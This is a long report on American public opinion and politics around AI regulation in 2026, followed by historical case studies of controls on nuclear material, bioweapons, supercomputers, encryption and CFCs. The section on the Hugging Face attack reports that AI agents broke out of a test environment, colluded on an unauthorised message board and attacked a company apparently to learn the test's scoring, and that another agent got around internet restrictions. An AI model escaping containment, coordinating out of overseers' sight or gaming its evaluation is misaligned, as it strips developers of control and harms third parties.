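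Voters disagree about who should act, which is part of the problem. Fox's respondents split almost evenly between the technology industry (28 per cent), state governments (26) and Congress (24). In January 2026, 63 per cent doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). A politician who promises federal limits is therefore offering a popular policy that most voters expect the government to carry out badly.

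### Will anyone vote on it?

Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), an election survey published a day before the university's poll on AI, found that 71 per cent of registered voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. In WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), Quinnipiac analyst Tim Malloy paraphrases the choice as between a candidate who would "slow it down a bit" and one who is "more go, go, go". These hypothetical candidates differ only on AI, while real ones also differ on taxes, abortion and the war in Iran.

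AI ranks lower as a concern when pollsters ask voters to choose between issues than when they ask about it separately. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,765 adults in the days before the US midterm elections. *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) reports that 48 per cent of the registered voters among them named the cost of living as the top issue for their vote, 26 per cent democratic norms and 13 per cent immigration. Some 42 per cent called limits on building AI data centres "very important" or the most important issue, but a voter can call any number of issues very important.

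An NBC exit poll probably didn't offer AI as an answer when it asked voters for the country's most important issue, so AI's absence from the results is weak evidence that interest was even lower. Gândul's *Primele exit-poll-uri de la alegerile din Statele Unite*, a Romanian account of the poll, lists the economy at 39 per cent, followed by democracy, immigration, health care, foreign policy and climate, and these answers add up to 100 per cent.

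Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks opposition to AI data centres helped shape important races. Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas both campaigned on the issue and won. But the president's party usually loses midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that voters were also furious about living costs and the war.

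The CBS exit poll helps separate these explanations a little. AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and most people who opposed having one nearby voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans. For them, at least, party mattered more than data centres. These voters were also judging a building in their community rather than a limit on what OpenAI may train.

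### Did the industry's money lose?

Several accounts treat the elections as a defeat for AI money. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. The groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

Most of the money spent on the losing side probably came from the crypto industry, which spent $64 million against Sherrod Brown alone. If White's total includes that race, the AI groups accounted for little of it.

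NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares the results of two funding networks that fought specifically over AI. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation and has received money from the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won. Public First wants stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic and its head, Dario Amodei. It spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many people in safe seats.

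The two networks backed opposing sides in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Any legislator thinking of sponsoring a similar bill will have noticed that Bores lost, even though the network supporting him spent nearly twice as much.

By November, being known for AI regulation looked less politically risky. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, won a seat in the House. So did Manny Rutinel, who had written one in Colorado and made it central to his campaign. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a group close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost even though Trump had won the state by 18 points.

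But November was a weak test of AI money's influence, because both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly in general elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI groups changing their tactics in response to the backlash.

Candidates can win with donors' help and still support policies those donors oppose. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

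### Campaigners and company employees

A few groups campaign against advanced AI itself. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful general-purpose systems until developers know how to make them safe. It holds only legal protests. StopAI, an American group, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Police have arrested some of its members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco.

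The Future of Life Institute organised the broadest appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. The signatories range from the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

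The signatories could agree partly because the statement is so short. It gives no compute threshold and names no agency or penalty, whereas MIRI's draft treaty is mostly made up of such details. Some signatories would probably drop out if they had to accept that treaty's inspections.

Employees of AI companies published their own open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. In September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for independent evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised that OpenAI would do the same. A company can admit evaluators without slowing down. Coordination would be a greater sacrifice and may need a government's help, because competitors who agree among themselves to hold back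 a product risk breaking competition law.

Employees have influenced their company's politics in at least one case. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give the same again, but he withdrew after OpenAI's staff objected strongly to the campaign against Bores. The employees a frontier company would find hardest to replace can therefore pressure it without waiting for an election, but they don't have this influence over a start-up they don't work for.

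### The attack on Hugging Face

Many people who want limits on AI expect politicians to act only after an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to download (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in August. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had supposedly isolated them from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

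The attack does not seem to have changed public opinion much. In September, 53 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac calls "little changed" from March. In January, six in ten of Fox's respondents already thought the use of AI was moving too fast. After the attack, a similar share of AP-NORC's respondents, 64 per cent, said the same of its development. Even in September, more people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 per cent) than about autonomous agents (33 per cent). If the attack affected policy, it probably did so by alarming people in companies and government, or by giving those who were already worried a good example.

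OpenAI's reaction is the easiest to trace. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training in August and a hold on its largest planned run until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September. Later that month, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions, and the company paused most other work with its most capable models. It also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

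These pauses show that accidents can slow a frontier company, but also that a voluntary pause can be short when the company itself decides that it has fixed the problem.

The government's investigations are harder to attribute to the attack. Senator Josh Hawley's clearly followed from it, since he opened a probe into the breach itself in September. At the end of the month, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the leading AI companies. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the commission had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so this investigation may not have been a response to it.

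On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for them. Trump said they would "self-police", according to *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The accord is not legally binding, and its reported terms do not limit compute.

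The July attack may have helped bring about the accord, but so may OpenAI's newer incident, company leaders' calls for a slowdown, or an election five weeks away. The companies also had an obvious reason to prefer a voluntary accord to a law. The accord does not give voters what they say they want. In the Georgia poll of 1,000 likely voters in October, nearly seven in ten, including 61 per cent of Republicans, wanted the government to do more to regulate AI instead of leaving companies to regulate themselves.

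### Sixty senators and a president

The new Democratic majorities can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without anyone else's consent, and some members are eager to start. Senator Ed Markey says technology executives will "need to plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Passing a law is much harder because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, and Trump can veto any bill until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

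Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks it would help China. Most respondents to the CBS poll thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, and most also hoped for medical and scientific breakthroughs. Voters who want AI to slow down but also want to beat China can have both only if China slows down too. A treaty of the kind PauseAI and MIRI want therefore fits public opinion better than a cap on American companies alone, but it is much harder to get. Fear of China helps the chip bills before Congress because they are aimed at foreign buyers.

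The high bar in the Senate also protects the limits states have already passed. In 2025, Republicans tried to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into Trump's main budget law, but the Senate removed it. A House Republican introduced a bill for a temporary ban that September, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. In December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

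The funding networks still disagree over whether one national system should take precedence over state laws, which UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* describes as a key point of contention. A weak federal law that overrode state laws would leave developers with fewer duties than they have today, so a vote for "AI regulation" in Congress is not always a vote for stricter limits.

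Supporting such an override could lose a politician votes. In late 2025, a firm surveyed 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, a campaign group that opposes the override. Of those surveyed, 61 per cent of Democratic voters and 68 per cent of independents said they would be less supportive of a Democrat in Congress who voted to ban state rules. Voters often don't carry out such threats, and Demand Progress had a stake in the result, but the ban is still an unpopular position to defend in a primary.

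### Angry voters and badly aimed rules

Some critics fear that even successful pressure would produce the wrong rules. Angry voters ask for action on what they can see, such as a substation, a chatbot or a lost job, and politicians can satisfy them without regulating the training of dangerous models. In the AP-NORC poll, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Representative Valerie Foushee, one of Public First's main beneficiaries, promised after the election to regulate AI chatbots. A hurried law might also impose paperwork that Google could easily handle but a start-up could not.

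Companies can also shape a law written in a hurry. In 2023, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of the industry, told Vox that whenever OpenAI called for regulation, it wanted the rules to cover only future systems or models above some threshold, which would exempt everything it was already selling. OpenAI had also lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI law. Compute thresholds are open to the same objection, even when the people proposing them have good reasons.

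The record so far is better than the critics would predict. Voters supplied the pressure, but legislators who knew the subject wrote the California and New York laws. Both laws apply to the large developers whose models people fear most. Wiener and Rutinel will bring that experience to Congress. The demand with the broadest support, independent safety standards for AI companies, is also sensible.

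Standards for the companies that develop AI would still not address part of what worries people. Quinnipiac found that the most common fear is of humans using AI to do harm. Some of those humans would run a published model on their own hardware, and the standards would not affect models that companies have already published.

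## What happened when states controlled dangerous materials and machines?

If public pressure produced a law limiting AI hardware, governments could learn from earlier controls. Since the Second World War they have tried to restrict uranium, germs, fast computers, encryption and the gases in refrigerators, with very different results. They aimed most of these controls at other states, but private companies and smugglers evaded several.

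### Nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, all but five of the member states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that each state reports the amount and location of all the nuclear material on its territory. Inspectors measure the material, check the layout of buildings and use surveillance equipment, so that they would notice if any material went missing.

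Safeguards can concentrate on a few kinds of site because the material for a bomb is hard to make. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235. Most nuclear power stations need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and a weapon usually needs about 90 per cent. The isotopes are chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant separates them by their small difference in mass, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of linked centrifuges. The other route to a bomb, plutonium, requires a reactor and a plant to process its spent fuel. No small private group is known to have made bomb material by either route.

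The inspection system missed Iraq's secret work on uranium enrichment. Iraq belonged to the NPT and let inspectors visit its declared facilities, but it did this work at sites it had not declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the press had speculated but there was "no hard information", according to an account published by the IAEA, and national governments held what little else was known. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and member states passed them intelligence, including analysis of overhead images. In July 1991, Iraq admitted it had an enrichment programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq denied working on the weapons themselves until that October, and released much more information after General Hussein Kamel left the country in 1995.

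Iraq had also begun a crash programme to take highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that was under safeguards. The IAEA judged that this would have been a "blatant and readily detectable violation". Inspectors were therefore well placed to detect, though not necessarily prevent, the theft of material they had already counted, but they were unlikely to find a plant nobody had told them about.

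The IAEA responded with a reform called Programme 93+2, which PNNL, an American national laboratory, traces to the events in Iraq and North Korea. The reform led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, which requires states to report more and gives inspectors access to more places. Inspectors also began to take dust samples, because a few particles can reveal that someone has enriched uranium nearby. But the protocol is voluntary. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that 138 states were applying it by December 2021. Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* notes that Iran had stopped applying it that February. A former inspector interviewed by PNNL called the arrangements in Iraq "dream conditions for verification", but Iraq had accepted them only after losing a war.

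Baker finds no known major failure of the strengthened system. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because few states are known to have attempted a serious violation, and a successful secret programme would not appear in the record.

The Khan network is the nuclear case that most resembles private evasion of state controls. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s and took home centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. After helping Pakistan build its enrichment programme, he and several middlemen sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They ordered parts from ordinary engineering firms in several countries. Some of these countries had weak export controls, and some of the firms did not ask what the parts were for.

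Intelligence agencies rather than inspectors exposed the network. In October 2003, American and European authorities diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. Libya gave up its programme that December, before it had enriched uranium on any significant scale. Its engineers would still have had to assemble thousands of centrifuges and make them work together. Smuggled chips are easier to use, since an H100 works as soon as its new owner plugs in the server.

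### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union, which had helped negotiate the treaty, could veto Council action.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, far more than any AI project that a compute cap is meant to catch.

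Other governments got an early clue in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible. In 1992, after President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson began mapping where the victims had been when the spores escaped. Nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

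The clearest evidence of the programme's size came from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992. Despite its size, the programme had run for about fifteen years before a senior insider described it to a foreign government.

Inspections might have exposed it earlier, but they would have been harder than nuclear inspections. Microbes multiply, so recording how many grams a laboratory holds is of little use. The same fermenter can produce a vaccine one month and a weapon the next. Negotiators worked on an inspection system until 2001, when the United States rejected their draft, saying it would not catch cheats and would put companies' secrets at risk.

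The convention also obliges its members to prohibit biological weapons on their own territory, including those made by private groups. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo still tried to make such weapons in the early 1990s. It sprayed anthrax from a building in Tokyo, but the strain was a harmless one used in vaccines, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Aum's lack of skill, rather than the treaty or the police, protected the public. In 1995 the sect released sarin, a chemical weapon, in the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people.

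### Supercomputers

In the 1990s the United States limited exports of fast computers, much as it limits exports of AI chips now. It wanted to keep the fastest machines away from foreign weapons designers. It measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a unit like FLOP/s. These controls are the closest precedent for a fixed limit on computing performance.

Controlling exports of supercomputers was simple before the 1990s. There were only a few of them, American companies made almost all of them, and their speeds were in the low hundreds of MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). Then ordinary computers began to catch up. The table shows the export limits for a group of about 50 countries that included China and Russia,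 except for the first row, which shows a general limit.

| Limit set | Performance above which a sale needed a licence (MTOPS) | What reached or passed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Common laptops, by 1999 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | A laptop due on sale in autumn 1999 passed the military limit |
| July 1999 (military limit in force from 2000) | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones | Most new desktops in 2004 had 6,000 to 12,000 |
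| August 2000 | 28,000 | Clusters of ordinary computers had already reached about 70,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | A popular type of server with 32 processors, by 2002 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | The same type of server, whose arrival reportedly prompted the change |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, roughly doubling each year. Officials were mostly following the market. In August 2000 they chose 28,000 MTOPS because they expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months. In *U.S. Computer Industry Endorses New Export Control Proposal*, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports welcomed one of the increases but complained that new processors would soon make the new limits obsolete too.

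Officials explained their reasons in the White House's *Press Briefing by Chief of Staff John Podesta, Commerce Secretary William Daley* (1999). Daley showed reporters a PlayStation that the old rules would have controlled. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, asked how anyone could check the final use of a product when companies made 100,000 or a million of them a month. An accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999), called machines of up to 6,500 MTOPS "uncontrollable". Apple also ran into the limits that year, and Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the export ban on Power Mac G4* reports that the company's marketing boasted of a personal computer classified as a weapon.

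Besides the problem of faster processors, the rules applied only to single machines, so buyers could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the system was ineffective for this reason. Clusters built from readily available parts had reached two and a half times the newest limit, and one was in a research centre in India. Clusters were harder to run than a single supercomputer because their owners had to schedule and move data by hand, but people worldwide had the skills to do it.

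MTOPS was also a poor measure. It depended mainly on a processor's clock speed and did not account for how fast the machine could fetch data from memory. Experts found that the performance of real systems differed from their ratings by a factor of two. In 2006 the government adopted a new formula and deleted the special section of its rules on these computers, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

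Some violations came to light, though the US government had trouble looking for them. Exporters had to decide whether a customer was military. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* reports that in 1997 several computers went without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that Russia had installed 16 IBM computers at the site where Soviet scientists designed the hydrogen bomb. After two years of negotiations, Russia moved them to a commercial centre in the same town. China returned a computer that had reached a military institute in Changsha, but it did not allow the United States to check exported machines until 1998. By January 2002 there was a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for computers too old to matter.

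The government may have given up some control over computers earlier than the technology forced it to. When it relaxed the rules in 1996, it relied on a Stanford University study that lacked evidence that the computers were uncontrollable, according to *Export Controls* (1998), GAO's testimony to Congress. GAO also found that American manufacturers dominated the market and had reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in the countries of concern. Commercial interests had some influence too, as the computer industry had proposed the civilian limit of 12,300 MTOPS (The New York Times, 1999).

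GAO suggested physically modifying exported computers so that their owners could not upgrade them past the permitted speed. The Commerce and Defense Departments never examined the idea, which resembles today's proposals for chips that enforce limits.

The people who write AI rules seem to have learned that buyers can link chips into clusters. The November export rule counts linked data centres together, and the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website counts chips as one cluster if they share a building, work together or have connections faster than 25 gigabits per second. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls still depend on somebody being able to stop buyers from pooling weaker chips, and do not provide a way to do it.

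A lasting cap on AI would also be harder to maintain than the MTOPS limits were. Washington wanted to stay ahead of its rivals, so it could raise the limit whenever everyone's computers improved and still deny rivals the fastest machines. A cap meant to prevent a dangerous capability can't rise this way, and has to fall as training methods improve. Hamre's own example shows that a speed limit does little to prevent a fixed capability. American engineers had designed the stealth fighter on the equivalent of a 100-MTOPS machine, a twentieth of the speed of the new laptops, and "smaller machines just work longer".

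### Encryption and the Clipper chip

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, American law classed encryption products as munitions. The computer scientist Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that a company could make and sell strong encryption at home but needed a State Department licence to export it. Even offering free encryption software for download required an arms licence.

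The rules led many companies to leave strong encryption out of the versions they sold at home too, because they wanted one product for the whole world. Blaze regrets the timing, since engineers were then designing the foundations of the web, and users have lived with the resulting weaknesses ever since. Anyone who badly wanted strong encryption could still get it. The programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a free encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case without charges.

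In April 1993 the US government offered a compromise called the Clipper chip. It would give users strong encryption that companies could export, while giving the police a way to decrypt users' communications. This is the closest precedent for a control built into a chip.

Each Clipper chip had its own serial number and secret key, and two government agencies each kept half of a copy of that key. At the start of a call, the chip sent an extra 128-bit block containing its serial number, the key for that call (encrypted with the chip's own key) and a 16-bit checksum that let the other chip test whether the block was valid. Police who tapped the call could read the serial number, obtain both halves of the chip's key, and use them to recover the key for the call. To stop people from leaving out the block, the receiving chip did not decrypt anything until it had received a valid one.

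Blaze worked at AT&T, the only company that made a full product with the chip. In 1994 he found a way round the safeguard. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until the chip accepted one. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but the block would contain nothing the police could use. He did this through the tamper-resistant chip's normal connections, without opening it or discovering its secret design.

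The flaw alone did not end the Clipper chip, because engineers could have used a longer checksum. Most of the other problems had no such fix. Criminals had no reason to choose encryption that the government had announced it could read. Software could increasingly do the same job for free, while AT&T's Clipper telephone device cost more than $1,000. The encryption method was secret, so outsiders couldn't test it, and the store of keys would attract thieves. EFF, a digital rights group that campaigned against the chip, stresses public opposition and says the proposal was dead by 1996. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues instead that the decisive factor was industry's warning that such schemes would slow the American technology sector's growth abroad.

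The United States then relaxed its export rules for encryption. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary controls, and in January 2000 new rules let companies export mass-market encryption products of any strength to most countries after a review. *Mind the Gap* (2024) describes the outcome as the liberalisation of strong encryption.

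Clipper is a serious warning for designers of chips with built-in limits, but it does not show that such chips must fail. Clipper was voluntary and its users could switch to software, while a company training a frontier model has no software substitute for 100,000 AI chips. Clipper gives more reason to worry about foreign buyers, who would have had an American key in their telephones, and about secret designs. A single researcher broke the safeguard about a year after the government announced it. A regulator would be more likely to find such a mistake in time if it let outsiders attack a chip before the chip went on sale.

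### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. Two years later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which first cut CFC production and, after amendments, ended nearly all of it by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

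Of the five controls, the ban on CFCs was aimed most directly at private companies, and it worked best. A small number of chemical firms made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, made about a quarter. These firms could develop substitutes and sell them to the same customers, often at a higher price, so a ban would not put them out of business. CFCs had no important military use that governments felt they had to protect.

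Staying outside the treaty was also costly. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, and later could not import products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that refused to join would lose both its suppliers and its export markets. Developing countries received extra time to comply, and money from a fund that the richer members paid for. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

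*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that the NPT forbids members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to states without safeguards. The treaty drafted by MIRI's researchers would apply similar pressure by denying AI chips to countries that did not join. However, a country that gave up superintelligence would get no equivalent in return, whereas one that gave up CFCs could still have refrigerators.

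Scientists detected the protocol's one serious violation by measuring the atmosphere. CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, stays in the air for decades, and its concentration should have fallen steadily after production ended. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by about half since 2012. They calculated that someone was releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year, and their measurements suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

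Other researchers then combined readings from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind. They traced roughly half of the increase, or somewhat more, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency approached Chinese foam manufacturers, several of which admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and made better foam. The Chinese government began a crackdown, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen most of the way back.

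The violators were private businesses serving a market that the large chemical companies had left. They escaped notice for about five years, even though every tonne they released added to an atmospheric concentration that scientists were already measuring. Illegal AI training is harder to detect because no instrument can measure the world's total FLOP and show that it exceeds what developers have declared.

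### What do AI chips have in common with these cases?

The ratings below are rough judgments about each technology when governments tried to control it.

| | Producers | How easy to detect | Substitutes | Military value | Private profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Few, mostly owned or closely supervised by states | Easy at declared sites, hard at secret ones | None for a bomb | Very high | Modest |
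| Biological agents | Many laboratories and factories | Very hard | Other weapons | Disputed | Large, from medicines made with the same equipment |
| Supercomputers | Few at first, then every maker of fast processors | Fairly easy for one big machine, hard for clusters | Linked ordinary computers | High | Large |
| Encryption | Anyone who could write the software | Very hard | Free software | High | Large and growing |
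| CFCs | Few large companies, later some small illegal plants | Easy in the atmosphere, hard at the factory | Good ones within years | Very low | Moderate, and substitutes were profitable too |
| AI chips | Very few | Easy in large data centres, very hard in small clusters | Older and consumer chips, better methods | High | Very large |

AI chips resemble nuclear material most in their production. Only a few factories can make advanced chips, much as only a few plants can enrich uranium, and the largest users need big sites that use a lot of power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further and argues that compute determines what an AI system can do, just as the quantity of fissile material influences a weapon's yield.

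The comparison between AI and uranium is reasonable at any one moment but misleading over several years. Physics sets how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas the computing needed to reach a given AI capability has fallen threefold a year. A trained model, unlike a bomb, can also be stolen by copying it, which leaves the owner's version in place. Chips are somewhat like uranium, but a trained model is like encryption software, which governments failed to contain once people had published it.

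Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying rules for AI training that needs thousands of specialised chips. He argues that states have accepted worse intrusions than chip inspections. Nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even shared those of nuclear weapon bases. He also notes that every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA, for example, began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. On this view, governments should start an incomplete register of AI chips soon and strengthen it when they have the will. But his argument depends on researchers developing secure and affordable ways to check chips, and it does not extend to small clusters or gaming computers.

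AI differs most from the successful cases in how much profit private companies would lose. Few nuclear companies lost much business because of safeguards, and DuPont could sell replacements for CFCs. A frontier AI developer under a strict cap could keep selling its existing models, but it would lose the future product that it and its investors have bet their money on. When controls on supercomputers and encryption reduced companies' sales, the companies pressed for looser rules and largely got them.

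People who argue about AI tend to cite precedents whose outcomes support their position. Supporters of limits mention the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, while opponents mention Clipper. The notes to the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed by name the warships its members had to scrap. Japan later withdrew, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936, so opponents of limits can cite it too.

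It is also hard to tell from an outcome alone what caused it. According to the same notes, the NPT is generally credited with limiting the number of nuclear states, though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons outside it. Some other countries might have refrained anyway, because bombs are expensive or because an ally promised to defend them. Governments are also more willing to sign treaties that are easy for them to obey, which makes treaties look more effective than they are.

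The choice of precedent should depend on who would have to obey and what they would be hiding. Nuclear safeguards are a fair guide for a company with 100,000 chips in one place, and that includes their record of missing undeclared sites. The linked computers of the 1990s and the biological laboratory are better comparisons for 16 chips in an office. Governments found no reliable way to detect violations in either case.

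## When has public opposition stopped a technology?

Governments restricted uranium, fast computers and encryption mainly for national security. In other cases, the pressure came from citizens or the scientists doing the work, sometimes despite opposition from a government and a large industry.

Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that restraining technology is ordinary. She disputes the common view that the world has to follow a set technological path, writing that it "barely pursues any technologies". She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed drastically out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and much of medicine. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was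 killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also thinks commercial pressure is weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

Grace argues that an obstacle short of a permanent ban can still be worthwhile, for example if it delays a technology by ten years. But she offers her list of technologies as guesses and gives most entries only a line or two. A closer look shows that some of these technologies stopped for decades, some paused for a few months, and some continued in another country.

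### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. They called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and he postponed the experiment.

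In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. No law backed the request, but nobody is known to have defied it.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with guidelines that matched precautions to risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Scher and colleagues note that the guidelines still prohibited the most dangerous work, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) based its official 1976 rules on these guidelines.

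Those rules did not satisfy everyone in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments. Several Harvard scientists opposed it, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, sided with them. In July 1976 the city council asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to halt such work for three months, and later extended the halt. It also appointed a board of residents, including a nurse and a structural engineer, who listened to both sides for months. In January 1977 the board recommended allowing the research with slightly stricter precautions than the federal ones, and the council agreed in February.

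The NIH began to relax its rules in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s, as the feared accidents had not happened and tests had shown that the weakened bacteria survived poorly. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) presents Asilomar as proof that careful controls need not hold back science, and quotes Berg's 2008 statement that 33 years of experiments had produced no reported incident. But the controls were light for most of those years, so the record may only show that the danger was small to begin with. The scientists also had little money at stake in 1974. Most worked at universities on public grants, and Genentech, the first company to build a business on recombinant DNA, was not founded until 1976.

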